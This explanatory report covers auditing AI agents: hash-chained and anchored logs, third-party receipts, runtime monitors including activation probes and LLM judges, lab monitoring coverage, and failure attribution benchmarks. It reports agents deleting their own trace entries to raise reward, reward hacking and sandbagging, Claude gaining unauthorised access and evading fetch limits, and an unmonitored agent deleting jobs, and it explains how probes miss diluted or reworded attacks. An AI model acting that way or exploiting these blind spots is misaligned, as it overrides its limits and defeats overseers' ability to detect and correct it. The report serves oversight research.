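Recording in the operating system doesn't necessarily make the record complete. In benchmarks reported in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026), a system called SPADE lost 91% to 99% of its log entries at default settings. Another system, eAudit, avoided the losses, but it doesn't connect events into a graph that shows which ones led to others.

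An operator can avoid this kind of loss by recording each action before the agent takes it. A "fail-closed" recorder blocks the action if it can't write the entry, so the shop stops paying refunds whenever its log is down. AgentTrace, the research system with wrappers, instead lets the agent continue when recording fails.

### How anyone can tell that something is missing

Suppose a log contains 497 refunds. Whether that is complete depends on how many the agent paid, and the log can't settle this. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore measures coverage against a list of expected events:

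coverage = expected events found in the log ÷ events expected

If the payment company's statement lists 500 refunds and the shop's log contains 497 of them, coverage is 497 ÷ 500, or 99.4%. The expected number has to come from a source other than the log. If the shop took it from its own log, coverage would be 497 ÷ 497, or 100%, and the three missing refunds would go unnoticed. Even an independent list covers only the kinds of event that someone thought to expect.

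Without a complete list of actions, an investigator can sometimes use two incomplete logs to estimate how many actions neither log recorded. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose a gateway recorded 80 actions, the operating system recorded 70, and 56 appear in both logs. The operating system recorded 56 of the gateway's 80 actions, or 70%. If it recorded 70% of all actions, the total is 70 ÷ 0.7 = 100. The two logs together contain 94 different actions, so about six are missing from both.

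This works only if the logs miss things independently. If both go down during the same network failure, they will agree closely and the estimate will be too low. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applied the method to agents. With two telemetry logs alone, the estimated range included the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the end state, meaning what the actions left behind, made it possible to count the missing actions. For refunds, the obvious end state to record is the balance of the shop's bank account.

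### A chain of three entries

Tools that check whether a record has been altered rely on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. The usual method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters however long the text is. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. No one has published a practical way to find a second text with the same SHA-256 hash.

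In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

*hₙ* = SHA-256(*hₙ₋₁*, entry *n*)

The open-source recorder that Zorz describes, halo-record, works this way, with 64 zeros standing in for the hash before the first entry. Three entries from the kettle refund might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
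| 1 | `get_order` returned `total: 4800` | 0000… | 3fa9… |
| 2 | `issue_refund` ran with `amount: 4800, currency: USD` | 3fa9… | b71c… |
| 3 | Agent told the customer that $4,800 is on its way | b71c… | 08e4… |

Suppose an employee changes the amount in entry 2 from 4800 to 48. Anyone who checks the chain recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets, say, e52d…, which doesn't match the stored b71c…. The employee can replace the stored hash too. Entry 2 then passes, but the check fails at entry 3, which still has b71c… as its previous hash.

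To hide the edit, the employee has to put e52d… into entry 3 and recompute the hashes of that entry and any later ones. This takes only a moment, because the calculation involves no secret. The rewritten chain passes every check. The only lasting difference is the final hash, which is now, say, 91ba… instead of 08e4…, so only somebody who had kept a copy of 08e4… would notice.

An entry that was never recorded is even harder to notice. If the refund call had bypassed the recorder, entry 3 would have directly followed entry 1, and the chain would still have been valid. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's surrounding software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

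Signatures don't fix this either. To sign an entry, software combines it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. An employee without the private key couldn't have re-signed the edited refund. But the shop holds its own key, so it can sign a false entry or leave one out, and the remaining signatures will still be valid.

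*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains why it is harder to prove that an agent stayed within a limit than that it exceeded one. If the shop's agent has a refund limit of $100, a single authenticated record of a $4,800 refund proves a violation, but even ten thousand authentic records of refunds within the limit don't prove that there were no violations. To prove that, the shop would need independent records in which any refund over $100 would have appeared.

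### Anchoring the log outside

Rewriting a chain changes its final hash, so a log's owner can make changes detectable by giving the latest hash to someone they don't control. This is called anchoring. In Brian Kuan's halo-record, a "witness" stores only the number of entries and the last hash. For the kettle refund, it would store "3" and "08e4…", and the rewritten chain would not match. These values reveal nothing about the customer. If the shop runs the witness itself, the comparison won't convince anyone else.

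An outside witness can expose entries that the record's owner deleted after the last comparison, but not a refund that the owner deleted before then or never recorded. The documentation for halo-record therefore goes too far in presenting a witness as a way to prove completeness. Kuan plans to fund the project by running a witness service, so he has an interest in the claim. He told Zorz that the project's users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

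The project gives no figures for speed. A similar tool, described in *AuditWeave* (2026), took 93 times as long to record a hash-chained event as to add a plain one to a list in memory. It still recorded about 44,600 events per second on a single processor core, far more than an agent that waits seconds for each model call will produce.

More elaborate systems add a Merkle tree, which makes it possible to prove that one entry belongs to a log without revealing the others. The software hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is

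*H*(*H*(*H*(*a*), *H*(*b*)), *H*(*H*(*c*), *H*(*d*)))

where *H* is the hash function. To show that *b* is in the log, the owner hands over *b* itself, the hash of *a*, and the combined hash of *c* and *d*. The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the anchored one. Each doubling of the log adds only one more hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of just 3 kilobytes. Public logs of website certificates already use such trees on a scale of billions.

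*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these parts into a system for agents. The system chains the events, builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100, and combines each tree's root with the previous result, so that a missing batch would show up. It then posts the new result to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep and no single party can rewrite. Each event has fields for the policy check, the human approval, and who delegated the task, which would fill some of the gaps found by Solozobov and by Ren and colleagues. The system leaves out the model's raw reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid logging it.

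To test the recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry follows it to reveal them. Adding the Merkle tree caught those changes too. Only anchoring caught a fork, in which the owner keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. The perfect detection rates mainly confirm that the program works as designed, since the outcome follows from the cryptography.

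The overhead is small. With everything switched on, recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch, which the software then had to sign. Anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, at assumed prices. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds in which an intruder could change entries before the system anchors them. Batches of 10 would cut that to 10 seconds but raise the low-fee cost to $22.95.

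Most companies probably don't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that storage that can't be changed once written is enough for internal audits, and that parties who can agree on a neutral service may do better with a timestamping authority, an organisation that signs a hash together with the time it received it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points to an existing internet standard for this. The case for a blockchain is strongest when two organisations have a dispute and haven't agreed on anyone to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't measure their system against the alternatives. Whichever anchor a company uses, it also has to keep the log entries, because they can't be recovered from a hash.

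### Receipts from the other side

Anchoring leaves the writing of the log to the agent's side. Another approach is to get the record from the system that received the agent's request, much as a shopper gets a receipt from the till. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, sets out a protocol for this called Sello:

1. The owner gives the agent a digital pass that contains the owner's public encryption key.
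2. The agent shows the pass when it calls a service, such as a payment company.
3. The service carries out or refuses the request, then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public log built on a Merkle tree.
5. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the pass.

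Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge such a receipt, because they don't have the service's key. In Figuera's measurements, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send the receipt to a public log. A receipt is 467 bytes.

If the kettle shop paid its refunds through an outside company, the receipt would be strong evidence of what the agent requested. The shop would have to keep the original request, with 4800 in it, to show that its hash matches the one in the receipt. The receipt wouldn't help anyone discover that the total was misread, because that happened before the request.

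An agent that deletes a file on its own machine calls no service, so the deletion produces no receipt. A service could also collude with the company that runs the agent, and a log operator could return only ten valid receipts when there are twenty. The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera acknowledges that none do so yet.

### Recording out of the agent's reach

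Agents sometimes tamper with their own records. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* cites cases in which agents deleted their trace entries, some because someone asked them to and others unprompted because it raised their reward. The basic precaution is to send each entry immediately to a store where the agent's account can add entries but can't change or delete them.

That protects the entries the agent's software sends. To catch actions the software doesn't report, the recorder has to run outside it, such as in a gateway or in the operating system, where Zheng and colleagues put AgentSight's probes. An agent with administrator rights on the machine might be able to switch off such probes, so the operator also has to restrict those rights.

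None of this constrains the operator, which can turn off any recorder it runs. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, but have not yet built, a version of the gateway that runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. A customer could then check that the gateway was the published, unmodified version without trusting the operator. A stolen key or a route around the protected part could still leave actions unrecorded.

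## How are bad decisions noticed while the system is running?

The kettle refund took six seconds, so nobody at the shop could have read its trace before the money left. Only software can check decisions at that speed. The options range from simple rules, which cost almost nothing to run but check little of the trace, to a second language model that reads all of it and may cost as much to run as the agent.

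### Rules and statistical alarms

The monitor that needs the least computation is a fixed rule on tool calls. The shop could block every call to `issue_refund` above $100 that has no approval number. This check takes a tiny fraction of a second and would have stopped the $4,800 payment. But a rule catches only what its author thought of. Even a rule that no refund may exceed the order total would have let this payment through, because the order software returned 4800 and the agent asked to refund 4800.

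Rules can also cover the order of steps. A rule against cancelling an appointment before confirming a new one would have stopped the medical scheduling agent described earlier. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), developers can see such sequences in tracing products but rarely turn them into automatic checks.

A statistical alarm compares an action with what is normal. Suppose the shop's refunds average $60, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of $40. The alarm computes

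*z* = (*x* − mean) ÷ standard deviation

for each refund *x*. For the kettle, *z* is (4,800 − 60) ÷ 40, or 118.5. An alarm set to go off when *z* exceeds 4 would flag every refund above $220. That includes an honest refund for a $900 television, but not a $48 refund to someone who never bought a kettle. An operator can apply the same calculation to the number of tool calls in a run or of refunds in an hour, even without recording any content.

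### Probes

Neither kind of monitor responds to what a text means. Of the monitors that do, a probe uses the least compute. It is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, which are numbers the model computes anyway, so the only extra compute goes to running the probe. In practice, the company running the model has to install the probe.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They took activations from a layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, while it read users' requests. For a text *S* with *n* tokens, the simplest version is the linear probe:

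*f*(*S*) = (1/*n*) · (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*xₙ*)

Here *xⱼ* is the list of activations for token *j*, and *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation. To score a token, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, which is written *w*·*xⱼ*. It then averages the scores of all the tokens. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until texts that people have labelled as attacks tend to score higher than texts labelled as harmless. In use, the software converts the average into a number between 0 and 1 and raises an alert if that number is above a threshold.

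Averaging scores across tokens can hide a short attack in a long text. Suppose each token of a 20-token attack scores 8 and every ordinary token scores −1. If that attack is pasted into 900,000 tokens of program code, the average rises only from −1 to −0.9998, which is too small a change for any usable threshold to detect. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the averaging probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts.

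One remedy is to use the highest token score instead of the average:

*f*(*S*) = max(*w*·*x*₁, *w*·*x*₂, …, *w*·*xₙ*)

In the example, taking the maximum token score gives 8 however much code surrounds the attack. But the longer the text, the more likely it is that some harmless token will score high by accident. If this happens to one token in a million, and tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.05% for a 500-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues tested more elaborate probes that take maximums, called MultiMax. One missed only 0.4% of the attacks in long prompts but raised false alarms on 7.8% of ordinary long prompts. Another missed no attacks but flagged 82% of the ordinary prompts.

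The probe they selected for further experiments is a compromise. It slides a ten-token window along the text, computes a weighted average of the token scores in each window, and takes the highest average. A stray high-scoring token has less effect this way because its neighbours lower the average, while a harmful sentence can fill the whole window and keep the average high.

The table compares three probes with two language models prompted to judge whether the text was an attack. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

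| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns | Missed attacks, reworded | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 6.2 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 5.4 |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 2.6 |
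| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 33.9 | 2.2 |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. A probe that misses 42.5% of reworded attacks can therefore still have a weighted error of 2.6%. A company more worried about missed attacks would give them more weight and might choose another probe.

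Kramár and colleagues describe their probes as better than language models at one point and "comparable" elsewhere. "Comparable" seems fairer, since both Flash and Pro do slightly better than the probes in these results. The difference in cost is much larger, with the probes more than 10,000 times cheaper to run.

The probes are weakest on inputs unlike their training data. The rolling-window probe missed about 9% of short, direct attacks, but 26% of those that built up over several turns of a conversation and 42.5% of those another model had reworded. More varied training data helps with some of these inputs. An earlier type of probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on long prompts had a weighted error of 2.4%, but training it took 22 times the resources. Their own design had nearly the same error when trained only on short prompts.

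McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise "high-stakes" interactions, in which the text indicates that significant harm might follow, and the probes transferred well to real conversations. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text for the same purpose, and used about a millionth of the computation. The two studies' results are compatible, because a probe can work on one kind of unfamiliar input and fail on another. The tasks also differ. An interaction can be high-stakes and still go well, as when someone asks about chest pain and gets good advice, so a high score from these probes mainly shows which interactions deserve a closer look.

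Google now uses probes informed by this research in public versions of Gemini. They are designed to detect users who want to misuse the model, which is easier to define than an agent's mistakes. The kettle customer's request was harmless, so catching the misread total would require a probe trained on labelled examples of agents misreading amounts. Sparse autoencoders, another tool for reading activations, can find patterns without labels, but someone still has to work out what the patterns mean.

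### A second language model as judge

A language model can judge a run without special training. The operator gives it the trace and some instructions, such as "flag any payment that doesn't match the order", and it returns a score and usually a short reason. This is the only kind of monitor described here that could plausibly catch both the kettle refund and the sightseeing tour that an agent paid for as a conference activity. To catch the kettle refund, it would need to have access to the contents of the tool calls and to be told, or infer, that the order software reports amounts in cents.

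Reading everything this way is expensive. Kramár and colleagues estimate that having a comparably capable model check every interaction could double the cost of the service. After the attack on Hugging Face, the independent evaluator METR used AI to read the agents' records, including about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $400,000.

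Judges also make mistakes. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study in which models caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task. They also caught 71% to 81% of synthetic cases of deliberate underperformance. But they raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only 40% of the alerts were correct.

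Because probes are cheap and judges are more flexible, operators combine them in a cascade. The probe scores everything, and two thresholds decide what happens next:

- if the score is at or below the lower threshold, the request passes;
- if it is between the thresholds, a language model decides;
- if it is at or above the upper threshold, the system raises an alert.

In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a cascade in which a probe passed about 8% of requests to a language model had a lower error than either the probe or the model alone. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, the cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request. The cost was below 8% perhaps because the requests passed on were shorter than average. The saving is clear, but the gain in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

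### Holding an action or raising an alert afterwards

The refund rule holds the payment until the check is complete. Other monitors let the agent continue and raise an alert later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats these as separate safeguards, covering "blocking interventions" and "asynchronous monitoring" in different parts.

A monitor that checks actions before they take effect can prevent harm, but it delays each one, and every false alarm blocks a legitimate action, such as a refund. It also has to judge each action using only the part of the run that came before it. A monitor that checks actions afterwards can take minutes and use the whole run, including a customer's puzzled reply to a mistaken $4,800 refund, but by then the shop has to ask for the money back.

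The choice can depend on what the action would do. The shop might allow order lookups freely, review small refunds overnight, and hold large ones for a judge. It could also delay large refunds by an hour to give a slow monitor time to cancel a bad one. The shop should hold any request to delete a customer's only copy of a file, since the file can't be recovered after a later alert.

### Why most alerts are false

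Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and 100 of them are bad. Its monitor detects 90% of bad decisions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. This sounds accurate, but the daily result is:

- 100 × 90% = 90 true alerts;
- 999,900 × 1% = 9,999 false alerts.

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are true, or about 0.9%. Statisticians call this share the precision. It depends on how common bad decisions are (the base rate, *p*) as well as on the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *a*:

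precision = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

When bad decisions are very rare, false alarms about good decisions far outnumber correct alerts. If a person needs five minutes to review an alert, 10,089 alerts take 841 hours, or a full eight-hour day for about 105 people.

Now suppose a second stage, such as a language model, reads only the flagged cases and keeps 95% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones:

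- 90 × 95% = 85.5 true alerts;
- 9,999 × 2% ≈ 200 false alerts.

Precision rises to 85.5 ÷ 285.5, or about 30%, and three people can review the alerts in a day. The first stage missed ten bad decisions and the second misses another 4.5, so the system now misses 14.5 out of 100.

The improvement depends on the second stage keeping only 2% of the false alerts it receives, and on there being 100 bad decisions a day. The false alerts are good decisions that the first stage flagged, so the second stage may wrongly flag them too, and an error rate measured on ordinary traffic would be too low. With ten bad decisions a day instead of 100, the same two stages give a precision of about 4%. For the same reason, the 40% precision that OpenTools reports would fall if reward hacking were rarer in live traffic than in the study's logs.

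### What laboratories report about their own agents

AI companies run such monitors on the agents that their own employees use, mostly for writing code. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic listed among its safeguards automatic "offline" monitoring of its employees' use of Claude Code, in which the monitor reads the records afterwards.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it had run its monitor for five months on tens of millions of internal coding runs, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because OpenAI's staff were deliberately testing the system. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to read every one. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had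 reported. This is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy test because employees can only report problems they notice, and subtle ones could escape both them and the monitor.

The monitor reviewed sessions after they ended. An OpenAI researcher who worked on it wrote that more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI said that a faster system might eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

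#### How much the monitors cover

In March, OpenAI put the share of coding-agent traffic outside its monitor's coverage at less than 0.1%. Over the summer, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside the company examining the system as it stood on and before 21 July. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published a short account of their work. As Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports, they estimated that:

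- 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models, on one of its main interfaces, was eligible for monitoring;
- for the company's Codex coding agents on that interface, 99.2% was eligible;
- from May to July, about 10% of the eligible internal Codex traffic probably went unmonitored anyway.

"Eligible" means that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach a monitor. The 10% gap arose because the monitor skipped compaction, the step in which software shortens a long history so an agent can keep working. OpenAI's staff had found the gap themselves and fixed it during the exercise. The estimates are uncertain, partly because OpenAI had not logged some necessary data. They also leave out agents on an internal research service whose size the two researchers couldn't determine.

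The March figure and the later estimates cover different months and different traffic, so both could be right. A coverage percentage means little unless the company also states which agents it counted.

However accurate a monitor is, it can't catch bad decisions in runs it doesn't read. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitor of agents' written reasoning wasn't running on the agents involved. OpenAI's report on the incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), concludes that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is OpenAI's own estimate, and it concerns an alert that never happened.

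Anthropic had similar gaps. In August 2026 it disclosed that all of its cyber incidents had occurred in a part of its activity where it sampled only 0.2%. In another case, an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company then extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents.

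#### What the monitors found

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an unusually large two-stage search of transcripts, done after the events. The company had already found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed others in which the model also had internet access. When staff found and scanned those in August, they discovered a fourth incident from January, about seven months earlier.

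Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or just under 2%. In the second stage, Claude reviewed all the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first stage is more like a fixed rule than a probe, but like a probe, it makes the compute-intensive second stage practical by reducing the number of transcripts to review. It misses any incident that leaves no sign of internet access.

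Less serious problems were more varied, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic rates the real-world impact as minimal. Most of these actions would be hard to anticipate in a list of forbidden tool calls, because submitting a form or opening a short link is often legitimate.

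OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. The company paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests.

By October, OpenAI had expanded its monitor into a longer cascade, described in its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Probes first check the model's activations, then a model reviews the flagged activity, an agent investigates further, and another automated investigation follows. People respond to what remains. The design follows from the base rates, since each layer sees fewer cases than the one before and can examine each more thoroughly.

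Most of these figures come from the companies whose agents are under scrutiny. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, including whether monitors cover every internal use and whether they would detect an agent acting against its developer. They also want evidence that the monitors are trustworthy, because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Rein and Kaufman's exercise is an early example of such access, though OpenAI had the right to redact what they published.

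### From an alert to a reason

The four kinds of monitor would produce different alerts for the kettle refund. The rule would flag an amount above $100, the statistical alarm would give a *z* of 118.5, and a suitably trained probe would give a number such as 0.93. Each result shows that the decision resembles a problem somebody described, measured or labelled beforehand, but not that the agent read cents as dollars.

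A language-model judge might write, "The amount appears to be in cents." That comment would show an engineer where to look, but it is a second model's interpretation of the trace, and it doesn't explain why the agent misread the amount.

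## Which step of a run caused its outcome?

The engineer who gets the alert about the $4,800 refund can look for the mistake by reading all six spans of the trace. An agent that has worked for hours may leave hundreds of spans, and its mistake may appear in many of them, because later steps copy a wrong number into new messages, tool calls and summaries. To find the step that caused a failure, which is called failure attribution, researchers usually have a language model read the finished log. Rerunning the case with one thing changed takes more work but is a much better test of cause.

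### What counts as the faulty step

Write a failed run as a list of steps, *s*₁ to *sₙ*. Suppose someone replaces step *k* with a correct version and lets the agent continue from there. Let *Y*(*k*) be 1 if the new run also fails and 0 if it succeeds. Then

faulty step = the smallest *k* for which *Y*(*k*) = 0

The cause of a failed run can be defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Suppose one agent misreads a date in step 4, another repeats the wrong date in step 9, and a third puts it in a report in step 15. Correcting any of these steps might save the report, but under this definition, the cause is step 4.

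People can disagree about which step meets this definition, because someone has to decide what the correct version of a step would have been. Agents also behave partly at random, so a corrected run may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

Researchers score methods by agent accuracy, the share of failed runs in which a method names the right agent, and step accuracy, the share in which it names the exact step. Naming the right agent is much easier. If three agents take turns in a 30-step log, random guessing would find the right agent a third of the time and the right step one time in thirty. A developer who learns only which agent was at fault still has ten steps to check.

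### Reading the log

Most of this research uses the Who&When benchmark, from 2025. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. Ren and colleagues report that the best result at the time was 53.5% for identifying the agent and only 14.2% for identifying the step.

Newer models do considerably better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five of them to find the faulty step in Who&When logs. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29. Results are percentages.

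| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

On long logs, Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82% of cases but the right step in only 36%. The ranking of the models means little. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short and 28 long logs. If so, the best and worst models at identifying the step in long logs differed by only four logs.

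Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *CatchBench* on all 126 of Who&When's short logs. GPT-5.5 identified the right step in 45.2% of them, and repeated tests of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 gave 45% to 50%. Random guessing scores about 12%. Changing how the model reads the log, for example by having it repeatedly halve the range of steps to search, rarely helped.

Low scores on this task should be compared with those of a simple baseline. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reran one of Who&When's methods, with its original code, on a small model. The method's accuracy was close to the published figure but no better than that of a rule that used only a step's position in the log.

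Much of the difficulty seems to come from the length of the runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports results for seven models under generous scoring, which accepts an answer up to three steps before the marked one. The models averaged 40% to 44% over seven sets of tasks, but only 13% to 26% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of demanding programming tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes Traverse, a benchmark of 1,423 long runs from programming, computer use and science. Of these, 885 failed, and people have checked where the first mistake occurred. The failures arose naturally, so they should be closer to what a company would find in its own traces.

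#### Finding every error

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a different task, finding and classifying all the errors in a trace. Its 148 traces, in OpenTelemetry's format, come from agents that answered research questions or fixed software. Four specialists marked 841 errors in them, an average of between five and six per trace. Some are serious, such as when an agent writes that it will call a search agent but only prints the request. Others hardly matter, such as code that prints the first 20 characters of a file list instead of the first 20 entries.

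The strictest score, joint accuracy, requires a model to identify both the location and the type of an error correctly. The best model in 2025 reached 11%. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found that newer models did no better when they read a whole trace at once. When a model checked one span at a time, joint accuracy rose to 61.6% on the research questions and 63.8% on the software tasks. This is useful for operators because traces already come divided into spans.

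But a list of errors doesn't show why a run failed. A run with six marked errors may have failed because of one of them, a combination of two, or something nobody marked. Finding the cause requires knowing which corrections would have changed the outcome.

### Planted errors

One way to be sure which step caused a failure is to cause the failure deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) starts from successful runs. Its software replays the first part of a run exactly, inserts one error, and lets the agent continue. If the run now fails, the inserted error is the faulty step, because the run succeeded without it. This method produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 sets of tasks, far more than people could have marked by hand. *AgenTracer* also inserts errors, and reruns failed cases, to label training data. On Who&When, the small model trained on that data beat much larger general models from 2025 by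 up to 18 percentage points.

Scores can be much higher on planted errors than on natural failures. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that contains no language model. It counts words and word fragments in each step and learns from labelled failures which step to rank first. On Who&When Pro's text runs, which have planted errors, the program found the exact step in 88.5% of cases. Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small language model without special training, found it in 62.3%. On 218 natural failures from another benchmark, TraceElephant, the program's score fell to 27.1% and Qwen2.5-14B's to 23.9%.

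The comparison doesn't prove that planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones, because the runs differ in length. The Who&When Pro runs have about six steps each and the TraceElephant runs about 27, so random guessing scores 31% on Who&When Pro and 9% on TraceElephant. Relative to chance, Qwen did no worse on the natural failures.

Two other results from Duan and colleagues are better grounds for suspicion. Hiding the content words in every step lowered their program's score by only about four percentage points, so it must rely heavily on a step's form rather than its content. On runs from agent software it hadn't been trained on, the program found 49.0% of faulty steps, while always guessing the last step found 49.4%. A company that trains such a program on one agent shouldn't expect it to work on another.

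### What small models encode but do not state

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations contain more information about the faulty step than its answer does. They had seven small open models read the Who&When logs, then trained probes, like those in the previous section, on the activations at the end of each step. A probe scores every step, and its prediction is the step with the highest score.

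The probes found the faulty step much more often than the models' written answers did. On short logs, Qwen 7B's answers named the step in 11% to 14% of cases, depending on which of three ways it was asked, while the probe found it in 48%. On long logs, the answers were right in at most 7% of cases and the probe in 29%. The researchers conclude that the models encode information about the faulty step that is missing from their answers. They then identified parts of each network that attend to the faulty step and parts that write the answer, and added a signal from the first to the second during the run. This raised Qwen 7B's step accuracy on short logs to 30%.

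Part of the gap may arise because the probes trained on logs in which people had marked the faulty step, whereas the models answered without any such examples. The probes could have learned what faulty steps in this benchmark tend to look like. Duan and colleagues' word-counting program, which also trains on marked logs, finds 37.5% of the faulty steps in the same collection of short logs, compared with 37% to 48% for the probes, depending on the model. So the activations seem to hold some extra information, but less than a comparison with the written answers suggests. The intervention's result is harder to explain this way, because the intervention changed the models' own answers.

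### When experts disagree

All these scores assume that each failure has one correct answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three specialists independently review 289 failed runs and mark every step they thought had contributed to the failure. A long log took each of them about half an hour. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one example, an analyst blames an agent for writing code instead of searching the web first, while another thinks that starting with code was reasonable.

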